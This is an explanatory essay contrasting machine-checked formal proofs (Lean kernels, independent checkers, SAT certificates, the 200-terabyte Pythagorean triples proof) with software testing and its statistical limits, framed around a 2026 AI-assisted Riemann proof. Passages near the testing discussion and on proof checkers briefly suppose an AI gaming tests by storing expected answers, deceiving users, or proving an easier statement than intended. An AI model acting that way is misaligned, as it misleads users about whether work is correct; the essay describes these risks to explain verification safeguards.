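# Trusting machine proofs that no one can follow, and how proof differs from testing software

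## What are a formal proof, a proof checker and a software test?

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows a statement must be true if certain starting assumptions are. For most of the history of mathematics, people wrote proofs and other people checked them by reading. Computers can now do both. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked it out with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it because several programs had checked the whole proof and accepted it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields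 medallist, said that no human yet fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Suppose a computer produces a proof that nobody can follow, and another program accepts it. What do we then know? People who work with software tend to answer that programs pass their checks every day and still turn out to be broken. That is a fair point about tests. Whether it applies to proofs depends on what a proof checker does, and on what "correct" means for a proof and for a program.

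### Informal and formal proofs

An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number, so the sum of two even numbers is even. This proof covers every pair, while trying a few pairs would only illustrate the pattern, as The Indian Express observes of the same example.

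A formal proof is a proof in a fixed logical language. Harrison (2008) explains that such a language allows only a limited stock of steps, and that its design usually makes checking a purely mechanical matter. The shortest specimen in LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* is a single line of Lean:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The statement is the part between the first colon and the `:=`. The proof is the word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which works when both sides compute to the same value. Here they do, so Lean accepts the line. If the 2 were a 3, Lean would reject it.

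Mathematicians have never quite agreed on what "proof" means. Schleicher (2024) distinguishes an idealistic definition, in which a proof is a sequence of deductions from axioms by formal rules, from a practical one, in which it is a sequence of arguments "that convinces an educated reader". He thinks only the practical definition is workable for any profound result. Mathematicians usually reconcile the two by treating a prose proof as a sign that a formal version exists. Alama and Kahle, for instance, hold that the central feature of a mathematical argument is that somebody could in principle turn it into a gap-free derivation from standard axioms.

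An opaque proof, one that no person can follow from start to finish, can again meet one definition without clearly meeting the other. If the checking programs worked properly, Alpöge's 17 million lines are a proof in the idealistic sense, and a far more complete one than mathematicians normally produce. It isn't obvious that they are a proof in the practical sense, because the many educated readers who are convinced were persuaded by a report that the argument had passed a check, rather than by the argument itself.

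### Proof assistants and kernels

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is a program in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and check them. Most of its software is there for convenience, to search libraries, fill in routine steps and simplify formulas. The kernel is the small part that determines whether a proof is accepted. Suppose a bug in Lean's simplifier generated an invalid proof that 2 + 2 = 5. As LambdaClass explains, the kernel would still reject it, because it checks the finished proof without relying on the simplifier. An independent checker is a second program, written by different programmers, that rechecks a proof after the kernel has accepted it.

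A person using Lean usually writes a script, which Lean expands into a proof object that the kernel checks. The essay *Proof Style* distinguishes such a script, which may be little more than a program for constructing a proof, from the proof object in some formal system.

A formal proof therefore looks much like software, and the phrase "17 million lines of code" strengthens that impression. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a statement corresponds to a type (a description of the kind of value that a piece of code returns), and a proof of the statement corresponds to code that has that type. When Lean checks a proof, it checks that the code has the type its author claimed. But nobody has to run the proof afterwards. Lean leaves theorems out of the compiled program, and a proof that has passed the check cannot later fail on some untested input, as an ordinary program can after it compiles.

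### Specifications and tests

A specification is an exact statement of what a program is supposed to do. Lean's home page shows one for binary search, a fast way of finding an item in a sorted list. Under this specification, if the search returns nothing, the item must not occur anywhere in the range searched. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. For example, a test might give a sorting program the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3.

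The same software can be both tested and proved correct. In slides for a March 2026 talk, titled *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The translation passed zlib's test suite, and the AI then proved it correct: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." De Moura created Lean, and the theorem is narrower than his description. His slides for a talk that May, also titled *Lean*, print it in full. It establishes that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level, provided the data is smaller than one gibibyte (1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes). That covers vastly more inputs than any test suite could, but it excludes larger files. It also doesn't establish that the compressed data is smaller than the original, since two functions that returned their input unchanged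 would satisfy a round-trip condition of this sort.

### What "correct" means

A proof is correct if its conclusion follows from its premises, so it can be correct even if nobody understands it. A correct proof can also be trivial. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. The premises don't have to be true either. From the assumption that some whole number is both even and odd, one can correctly prove that 1 = 2. The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem's assumptions can ever hold.

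A program, by contrast, is correct only relative to a specification, which it must meet for all permitted inputs when run. A weak specification is easy to meet. LambdaClass gives the example of a sorting function with a proof that its output has the same length as its input, although the output could still be out of order. The permitted inputs set the range of the claim, as the size limit does in the zlib theorem. The program must also meet its specification on a physical machine, which has finite memory and numbers of finite size, and where the idealised whole numbers of mathematics may not be available.

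The output of a single computation is correct if it is the value somebody wanted. This is a much weaker property than the program being correct, since a faulty program can give many right answers.

### Prose, formal code and bare computation

News reports about AI and mathematics tend to confuse three different products. One is an informal proof, which is written in prose. Someone still has to check it, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. A day later three had been removed, because a sign error in one had invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used. The Indian Express reports that 300 of the remaining 719 main results, about 42 per cent, also had a formal version in Lean.

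An AI system may instead write the proof in a formal language, as Claude did for Alpöge. A checker can then examine every step, so it doesn't matter whether the AI is a reliable mathematician or guessed its way to the proof.

People may also simply believe the result of a computer's calculation. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported in 2021 that trillions of zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the Riemann hypothesis puts them. This does not settle the hypothesis, since there are infinitely many zeros. Anyone who accepts the result without repeating the work trusts that the program was right and that the machines ran it properly. Sometimes other people can't repeat the work. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, posted a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes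 equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release with the paper, so nobody outside the project can fully check the result until they release it.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a different result about the Navier–Stokes equations and published both a 166-page prose report and a Lean proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, noted that mathematicians were still reviewing the report and had to check, among other things, whether the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim. A later preprint argued that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the report. If so, even a flawless Lean proof would leave the report's argument unchecked.

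### A true theorem, a passing test suite and a wrong program

The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n+1)/2. For n = 10, that gives 55. The standard proof, by induction, shows that the formula holds for n = 1 and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

For n = 1 the sum is 1, and the formula gives 1 × 2 / 2 = 1. Now suppose the formula holds for some number k, so that 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k+1)/2. Add k + 1 to both sides. The right-hand side becomes

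k(k+1)/2 + (k+1) = (k+1)(k+2)/2,

which is the formula for k + 1. So it holds for 1, hence for 2, hence for 3, and for every whole number after that.

The formal version is not much longer. In *Proving equations with divisions?*, Chu (2025) asked other Lean users for help with a closely related theorem, and one reply quoted a proof of the formula from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*. It takes the same approach as the prose proof but adds a step, because Lean rounds down when dividing whole numbers, so 7/2 is 3. The proof therefore begins by clearing the denominator and shows that n(n+1) is exactly twice the sum. The prose proof skips this step because any reader can see that one of two consecutive numbers is even.

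Now consider a program that computes the formula, here in the language Java:

`static int sumTo(int n) { return n * (n + 1) / 2; }`

The program gives wrong answers for large n, even though it looks like a transcription of the theorem. A Java `int` occupies 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. When a result goes past that limit, it wraps around to the most negative number available and continues up from there. If we test the program on every n from 1 to 46,340, comparing each output with a sum obtained by plain addition, all 46,340 tests pass. At n = 46,340 the product n(n+1) is 2,147,441,940, just under the limit. At n = 46,341 it is 2,147,534,622, which exceeds the limit, so the machine stores −2,147,432,674 instead. It then halves that number and returns −1,073,716,337, when the right answer is 1,073,767,311.

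The right answer would have fitted, but the intermediate product is too large. A program that halved whichever of n and n + 1 is even before multiplying would work up to n = 65,535. The theorem still holds because it concerns whole numbers, which have no upper limit, while the program computes with numbers that do.

The program violates the specification "return the sum of 1 to n whenever that sum fits in 32 bits", but one could prove that it meets the same specification with the inputs restricted to n ≤ 46,340. The tests pass under either specification, so they can't show which one the program meets. They were also poorly chosen. A tester who drew positive 32-bit integers at random would almost certainly have found a failure on the first attempt, because the program gives the right sum for only about one in 46,000 of them.

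### How a proof can be opaque

Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can read all of it and understand it. A proof can be unsurveyable for several reasons, which have different remedies.

The most obvious obstacle to following a proof is its length. Reading 17 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. But the same theorem may have shorter proofs. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge guessed most of his proof was unnecessary. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and one of about 300,000 lines that they had written to be readable (Techno-Science, *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

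The readable version is four times as long as the compact one, which suggests that a short proof may pack a lot into each step. In the thread that Chu started, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard finished a proof with `grind`, a command that runs Lean's general-purpose automation on whatever remains to be proved. Another user, Aaron Liu, complained that this was cheating, and Buzzard replaced `grind` with two commands that were more specific. Both versions prove the theorem, but the second gives the reader slightly more information about how.

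A proof may also fail to explain its result even when each step is easy. The induction above is a mild case, since it confirms the formula without showing where it comes from. If you write the numbers from 1 to n in a row, and the same numbers backwards underneath, each of the n columns adds up to n + 1. Twice the sum is therefore n(n+1), which explains the formula. For the Riemann proof, someone has to supply this kind of explanation separately, and the work is slow. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI systems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that the draft still rests on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

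Finally, the concepts may be unfamiliar, which depends on the reader as well as the proof. Alpöge admitted that he had limited mastery of some of the mathematics in his own result, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). A specialist in automorphic forms might find those parts routine but be unable to follow others.

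## What can testing show about a program?

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion after calculating how long it would take to fully test a machine at his university that multiplied pairs of 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would therefore perform almost none of the multiplications it was built to do in its working life. Its users needed it to get every one right, though, because they couldn't know in advance which ones they would ask for.

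The 2^54 cases in Dijkstra's example could now be tested in about seven months, at a billion tests a second. But a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, which would take about 10^22 years at the same speed. Dijkstra's remark that testing can't show the absence of bugs is too strong for programs with few enough inputs to try them all, as the newsletter post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, but most useful programs have far too many inputs for that.

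Engineers test many things on a sample, but this is less reliable for programs, because changing a single bit can change everything that follows. In a later talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra used a hammer as a contrasting example. If it works on the smallest nail and the largest, we assume that it works on the nails in between, because a small change in the nail makes only a small change in how the hammer performs.

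Consider a program, again in Java, that decides whether a year is a leap year:

`static boolean isLeap(int year) { return year % 4 == 0; }`

The leap-year program returns yes when the year is divisible by 4. The programmer forgot that in the Gregorian calendar, a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The program is therefore right about 2096 and 2104 but wrong about 2100, and a tester who checked only the first two would see no sign of the error. Nor could the tester overload the program, as an engineer might overload a bridge, and infer that it will cope with ordinary use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that software in general fails because of specific combinations of events, and that there is usually no identifiable stress to increase.

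### What a run of passes establishes

If the tester chooses the inputs at random, passing tests can still support a statistical claim about how often the program fails. Even then, the program may have a fault.

Let p be the probability that the program gives a wrong answer on an input drawn from its operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that it meets in use. One test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run of n tests would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

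(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So

p ≈ 3/n.

If a program passes all n of its tests, statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n, because a program that failed more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

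The leap-year program illustrates the bound. The calendar repeats every 400 years, and the program gets three years wrong in each cycle, so if all years are equally likely, p is 3/400. A hundred random tests would miss the fault 47 per cent of the time. Four hundred would miss it about 5 per cent of the time, as the formula predicts.

To claim at 95 per cent confidence that a program fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. That is practical for many programs, and less demanding targets need fewer runs. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company offered its regulator a statistical demonstration that the system would fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Such a demonstration takes 3,000 failure-free demands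 for 95 per cent confidence and 4,600 for 99 per cent, according to the tables in Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

It is tempting to read "95 per cent confidence" as a 95 per cent probability that this particular program is good enough. The derivation doesn't give that. It says how often a program at the limit would get through the tests, and the probability that this one is good also depends on how plausible that was beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to put the prior belief into the calculation. For an observer who starts out with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing, they find that the probability of a further t hours without failure is

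t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one tenth. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of the program can arrive at a higher chance, but that conclusion then rests mostly on the opinion. In one example, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe roughly that before the testing begins.

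### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this rate leaves a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

By the 3/n bound, showing that a system meets the requirement takes 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a stricter target, a 10^-9 probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of a system that barely met this target would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running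 at once, they would wait an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

As programmers find and remove faults, failures become rarer, and statisticians can fit a curve to this trend and extrapolate to predict future reliability. But the trend flattens, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first and leave the rare ones behind. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, raising the average time between failures by a factor of less than four took nearly twelve times as much testing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If 5,000 customers ran a program with one such fault continuously, it would cause about one error a year among them.

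Butler and Finelli extrapolated the curves for six experimental programs down to the failure rate that the ten-hour target requires. Even if the curves held that far, the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

Another idea is to have three teams each write a version of the program, then use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10^12 runs. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are hard for everybody. For example,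 three programmers who know the calendar only roughly may well all forget that most century years are not leap years.

Software can still be extremely reliable. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But such a record takes years of use in very many places, and people have to decide whether an aircraft may fly before it has one. In practice, certification doesn't depend on such a record. Sundell, in *Safety-Critical Software*, notes that regulators often require a certain amount of testing without requiring evidence of a given failure rate.

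Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so very long tests on simulated hardware are now feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has shifted the limits of what testing can show. They also complain that people cite their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when it set none. The limits depend on the system and on how much evidence testers can collect. But as the number of tests grows, the weak point tends to become something else, such as the software that runs the tests and checks the answers.

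### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n bound assumes that the tester knows the operational profile, that the tests are independent and that someone notices every wrong answer. All three assumptions fail in practice, often without any visible sign.

A program's failure rate depends on how it is used as well as on its code. The leap-year program never fails if its users ask only about the birthdays of living people, because the divide-by-4 rule happens to work from 1901 to 2099. It might pass a million such tests and then fail in its first week at a pension company whose forecasts run past 2100.

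Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the profile in future use must be identical to the one in the records, because even a tiny difference can cause failures. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records usually leave this mode out, since it isn't part of ordinary use. Suppose a new customer's data match the records except that they occasionally contain that combination. The software will then occasionally fail, however many failure-free hours the supplier can document.

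Sometimes nobody knows all of a program's inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it didn't depend on satellite-navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

Tests are harder to make independent than they seem, because programs can keep data from earlier tests. A fault may appear only after a counter has filled up or two earlier requests have left the memory in an odd state, and in that case a thousand short tests can't replace one long one. Restarting the machine doesn't necessarily help. Ladkin and Littlewood relay an observation that the core of the Linux operating system deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to supply unpredictable starting values for its random-number generator, so each run starts with something left over from the last.

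Repairing a program also restarts the count of tests it has passed. If a tester finds a fault on test 2,000, has it fixed and stops after test 3,000, the program that customers receive has passed 1,000 tests, because the earlier ones were run on a different program. Those earlier tests are still useful evidence if the repair was small and clean, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and the formula doesn't account for how careful the programmer was.

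The remaining assumption leads to what software engineers call the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, such as a person, a table of answers or another program. Suppose the oracle detects only a fraction d of the wrong outputs. If n tests find no failures, the bound on the rate of detected failures is 3/n, so the bound on the real failure rate is 3/(dn). An oracle that catches half the errors doubles the bound. If the oracle makes the same mistake as the program, then d is zero for that mistake and no number of tests will reveal it. Microsoft Excel, for example, treats 1900 as a leap year to stay compatible with an older spreadsheet. A tester who used Excel as the oracle for our leap-year program would mark its wrong answer for 1900 as correct.

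Many programs are written because nobody has a list of the right answers. Nobody could look up the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to check the calculation that located trillions of them. A tester can often check some property of the output instead, for example that a sorted list is in order and contains the same items as the original. Even when there is a way to judge an answer, Butler and Finelli point out that doing so often takes much longer than producing it, which makes their estimates of testing time optimistic.

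### Coverage, mutation testing and fuzzing

Most programmers choose test inputs that they think might cause trouble, rather than sampling from an operational profile. This is usually a better way to find faults, but it doesn't give them a failure rate.

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Tests show nothing about code they never run, so low coverage is informative, but high coverage is much less so. A single test of `isLeap`, on the year 2024, runs every line of the program and gives 100 per cent coverage. The fault is that the programmer left out a rule, and a coverage tool can't detect missing code.

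Mutation testing examines the tests themselves. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the program, one at a time, and checks whether at least one test then fails. Suppose the tests for `isLeap` check that 2023 is not a leap year and that 2024 is. If the tool changes the divisor from 4 to 5, the program gives the wrong answer for 2024 and the tests catch the change. If it changes the divisor to 8, both tests still pass, because 2024 is also divisible by 8. The programmer now knows that the tests are weak and can add 2028 to strengthen them. Mutation testing therefore shows that the tests can detect faults like the planted ones, but it does not reveal that the program is missing the century rule.

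In fuzzing, a tool runs the program on an enormous number of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and often favours those that reach new parts of the code. It usually checks for crashes, hangs and illegal uses of memory. These checks largely avoid the oracle problem, since a crash is wrong whatever the right answer was, and make fuzzing very good at finding security flaws. But a fuzzer of this kind doesn't detect outputs that are merely wrong. It could run `isLeap` on every possible year and report nothing. If the tester has it compare each answer with a reliable calendar library, it will find the fault after trying about 133 random years on average.

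The 3/n formula doesn't apply to fuzzing runs, though. Their inputs are deliberately unlike those of normal use, so a billion runs without a failure don't show how often the program will fail for its users. The runs are still useful because they show that a determined search for one kind of failure found none.

These limits matter more now that AI systems write so much code, because people often judge that code by whether it passes a set of tests. `isLeap` would still have passed the tests for 2023 and 2024 if an AI system had written it, and adding a test for 2028 wouldn't have helped.

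An AI system that can see the tests can keep revising its code until it passes them all, as human programmers do too. The tests have then helped to shape the program, so they are no longer an independent sample of its behaviour, and (1 − p)^n isn't the probability that it would pass them. In the extreme case, code that only stored the expected answers would pass every test and fail on almost all other inputs. The bound becomes usable again if someone draws fresh inputs from the operational profile after the code is final. If they draw 3,000 and the code gives the right answer on all 3,000, its failure rate is probably below one in a thousand, no matter who or what wrote it.

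## How can a machine check a proof that nobody has read?

A proof checker compares every step of a formal proof, not just a sample, with a fixed list of rules. This doesn't require understanding the proof's subject or overall strategy.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, with ten plausible choices at each step. A mathematician or an AI system has to find a sequence that works among 10^50 possible ones, nearly all of them useless. Anyone checking the proof only has to check its 50 steps.

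### Checking a proof line by line

Consider the theorem that if "p and q" is true then "q and p" is true, whatever statements p and q stand for. A formal proof of it needs four rules:

- *Left*: from "A and B", conclude A.
- *Right*: from "A and B", conclude B.
- *Join*: from A and B, conclude "A and B".
- *Discharge*: after deriving B from the assumption A, conclude "if A then B".

The proof is five lines long:

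1. p and q (assumption)
2. q (*right*, from line 1)
3. p (*left*, from line 1)
4. q and p (*join*, from lines 2 and 3)
5. if p and q, then q and p (*discharge*, from lines 1 and 4)

At line 2, the checker looks up line 1, confirms that it is two statements joined by "and", and compares the right-hand one with line 2. Both are q, so the step passes. At line 4, it joins lines 2 and 3 in that order and gets "q and p", which matches line 4. The check doesn't depend on how the proof reached those earlier lines. If line 4 cited lines 3 and 2 instead, the result would be "p and q" and the checker would reject the proof, even though a human reader would see what the author meant.

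Together, these small comparisons guarantee the conclusion because the rules never lead from true statements to a false one. If line 1 is true, so are lines 2 and 3, and therefore line 4. The same reasoning works for a proof of any length. But one bad step can invalidate every later line that depends on it, so every line has to pass the check.

### The same proof as a Lean term

In Lean, the whole proof fits on one line:

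`theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`

The symbol `∧` means "and", and `→` means "if … then". In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair of proofs, one of p and one of q, which LambdaClass compares to a tuple in ordinary programming. The proof of `swap` is a function that takes such a pair, here called `h`, and returns a pair with the halves in reverse order.

The kernel checks this term by working out the type of each piece, from the inside outwards. Since `h` has type `p ∧ q`, `h.right` has type `q` and `h.left` has type `p`. The pair in angle brackets therefore has type `q ∧ p`, and the whole function has type `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`. This type is the statement of the theorem, so the kernel accepts the term. The five-line proof and the Lean term contain the same steps in different notation.

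Some steps take the kernel more work. To check a proof by `rfl`, it has to compute both sides of the equation and compare them, which can require a very long calculation. The part of the kernel that makes these comparisons is called a conversion checker. It is small compared with the rest of a proof assistant, but proving it correct takes a good deal of theory about the type system, according to *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025).

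### Why the author doesn't matter

In the second half of the 1960s, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, a formal language for mathematics, and his project produced the first computer program that checked proofs. Leibniz and Boole had toyed with the idea of checking proofs mechanically long before that, as de Bruijn recalled in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, but they had no machines to do it with.

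A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, if it stores each proof in full so that a small independent program can check it later. The proof can come from any source. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes a definition on which the checking program only has to see whether "the small number of logical rules are always observed". Lean, for example, has independent checking programs, called kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself.

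The checker has to be small because somebody has to check it too. If that takes another program, somebody has to check that program, and so on. Barendregt (2007) argues in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* that the last tool in the chain must be simple enough to stop this regress.

Some proof assistants, including Isabelle and HOL Light, use another method, dating from a 1970s system called LCF, to limit what needs to be trusted. Their programming language has a special type for theorems, and only a few functions, one for each basic rule, can create values of that type. The rest of the software can call these functions in any order but can't produce a theorem without them. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) treats this design and stored proofs as two ways to ensure that people need to examine only a small part of a large system. But an LCF-style system doesn't have to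 keep the proof, so there may be nothing to give to an independent checker afterwards.

Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* describes a division of labour in which people supply the proofs and the machine checks them. If an AI system supplies the proofs instead, the checker's job stays the same, even if the AI is incompetent or trying to deceive its users. The AI can write a persuasive commentary on a broken argument, but the checker processes only the proof. If the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only proofs that follow the rules, then a proof it accepts from an AI is as good as one from a careful mathematician.

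An AI system that can see the tests for its code makes them weaker evidence. By contrast, it can see the whole source code of a sound kernel and submit a million attempts without doing any harm, because whichever attempt gets through is a real proof. (A million attempts are also a million chances to hit on a soundness bug, if the kernel has one.)

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project to verify software and the hardware it runs on, in which AI systems write the proofs and no human reviews them. Trusting the results requires trusting the Lean kernel and the statements being proved, but not the AI systems.

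The statement of a theorem matters because an AI system could prove something easier than what its users wanted. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes one precaution against this. The program keeps the goal that the user typed at the start of the session and announces success only if the finished proof passes the check against that goal, so the software that searches for the proof cannot change it.

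### Certificates for computations

The same idea works outside proof assistants. A certifying algorithm outputs, along with each answer, a certificate that a simpler program can use to confirm the answer. For example, a program that reports that 91 isn't prime could output 7 × 13, and nobody would need to know how it found the factors. If a bug makes the program produce a bad certificate or none, the user will notice. A valid certificate also removes the oracle problem for that answer.

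It is usually easy to produce a certificate that something exists, and harder to produce one that it doesn't. Bright (2026), in *Can We Trust the Machine?*, gives an example from Ramsey theory. In any group of 28 people, there are either three who all know each other or eight who are all strangers. Grinstead and Roberts found an arrangement of 27 people with neither, which anyone can check quickly. But the claim about 28 people covers 2^378 possible arrangements. McKay and Zhang established it in 1992 with a computer search, and everyone else had to trust that the search was correct. The claim now has a 5.8-gibibyte certificate, which a checker verified in six hours.

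The 28-person certificate came from a SAT solver, which is a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula is normally a list of clauses, and each clause is a set of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Take these four:

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b), (not a or not b)

If the solver finds values that satisfy all the clauses, those values are the certificate. In this example no such values exist, because each clause excludes one of the four possible combinations, so the solver has to output a refutation.

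The refutation begins with the clause "a". To check it, the checker assumes that a is false. Then (a or b) can hold only if b is true, and (a or not b) can hold only if b is false. These conflict, so a must be true, and the checker adds "a" to the list.

Now (not a or b) forces b to be true and (not a or not b) forces it to be false. The checker hasn't assumed anything this time, so this conflict means the clauses themselves are contradictory. The certificate records this as the empty clause, which can't be true because it has no alternatives.

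The whole certificate is two lines, "a" and then the empty clause. It doesn't record why the solver tried a or how many dead ends it explored first. The only basic operation the checker needs is to find clauses with a single alternative left and see what they force.

DRAT, the standard format for these certificates, also permits some steps that don't follow from the earlier clauses, as long as they can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Such steps let a solver reason as mathematicians do when they write "without loss of generality". To check one, the checker may have to look through every clause that contains the opposite of a chosen variable. This is still mechanical, but less local than checking a line of the proof about "q and p".

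### The 200-terabyte proof

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The American mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour.

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) shows that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Checking the colouring for 7,824 takes about a second. The proof that no colouring exists for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

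They gave each number a variable, true for red and false for blue. Each triple produces two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one red number, and the other requires at least one blue number. Red and blue are interchangeable, so they could fix the colour of one number, 2,520, without loss of generality. After other simplifications, the formula had 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. They could not try every combination, because the number of combinations has 1,128 digits.

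They split the problem into a million cases and ran 800 processor cores for about two days. The solver produced a refutation for each case, and another proof showed that the cases together covered every possibility. Finding the result took about 35,000 hours of processor time, and checking it took about 16,000.

The proof was too large to share even when compressed to 14 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided up the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 processor hours and then check it.

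People can follow one small piece of the result. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour, and 625 and 7,800 both have the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can't have either colour. The reason the four numbers must be coloured this way is somewhere in the 200-terabyte proof, which Heule and colleagues call "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

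Later the same year, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reported a second check of the theorem, using a checker that had itself been proved correct. The proof first had to be rewritten in a more detailed format, which expanded it from 175 to 389 terabytes. The extra detail allowed a simpler checker, which never used more than 67 megabytes of memory. But it needed 2,608 days of processor time, nearly twice as much as the original search. A much simpler program can check a proof than is needed to find one, but checking doesn't always take less time.

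A valid refutation shows only that the clauses contradict each other. Someone still has to confirm that the clauses describe the colouring problem. Heule and colleagues generated the clauses with a 19-line program, short enough to check by hand.

### The projective plane of order 10

Before solvers produced certificates, mathematicians had to decide how far to trust a search that found nothing. The best-known case concerns finite projective planes, which are arrangements of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. A plane of order n has n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines, with n + 1 points on each line. The plane of order 2, for example, has seven points and seven lines. Mathematicians had constructed planes of order 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 and proved that there is none of order 6. Order 10, with 111 points and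 111 lines, was the first they couldn't settle.

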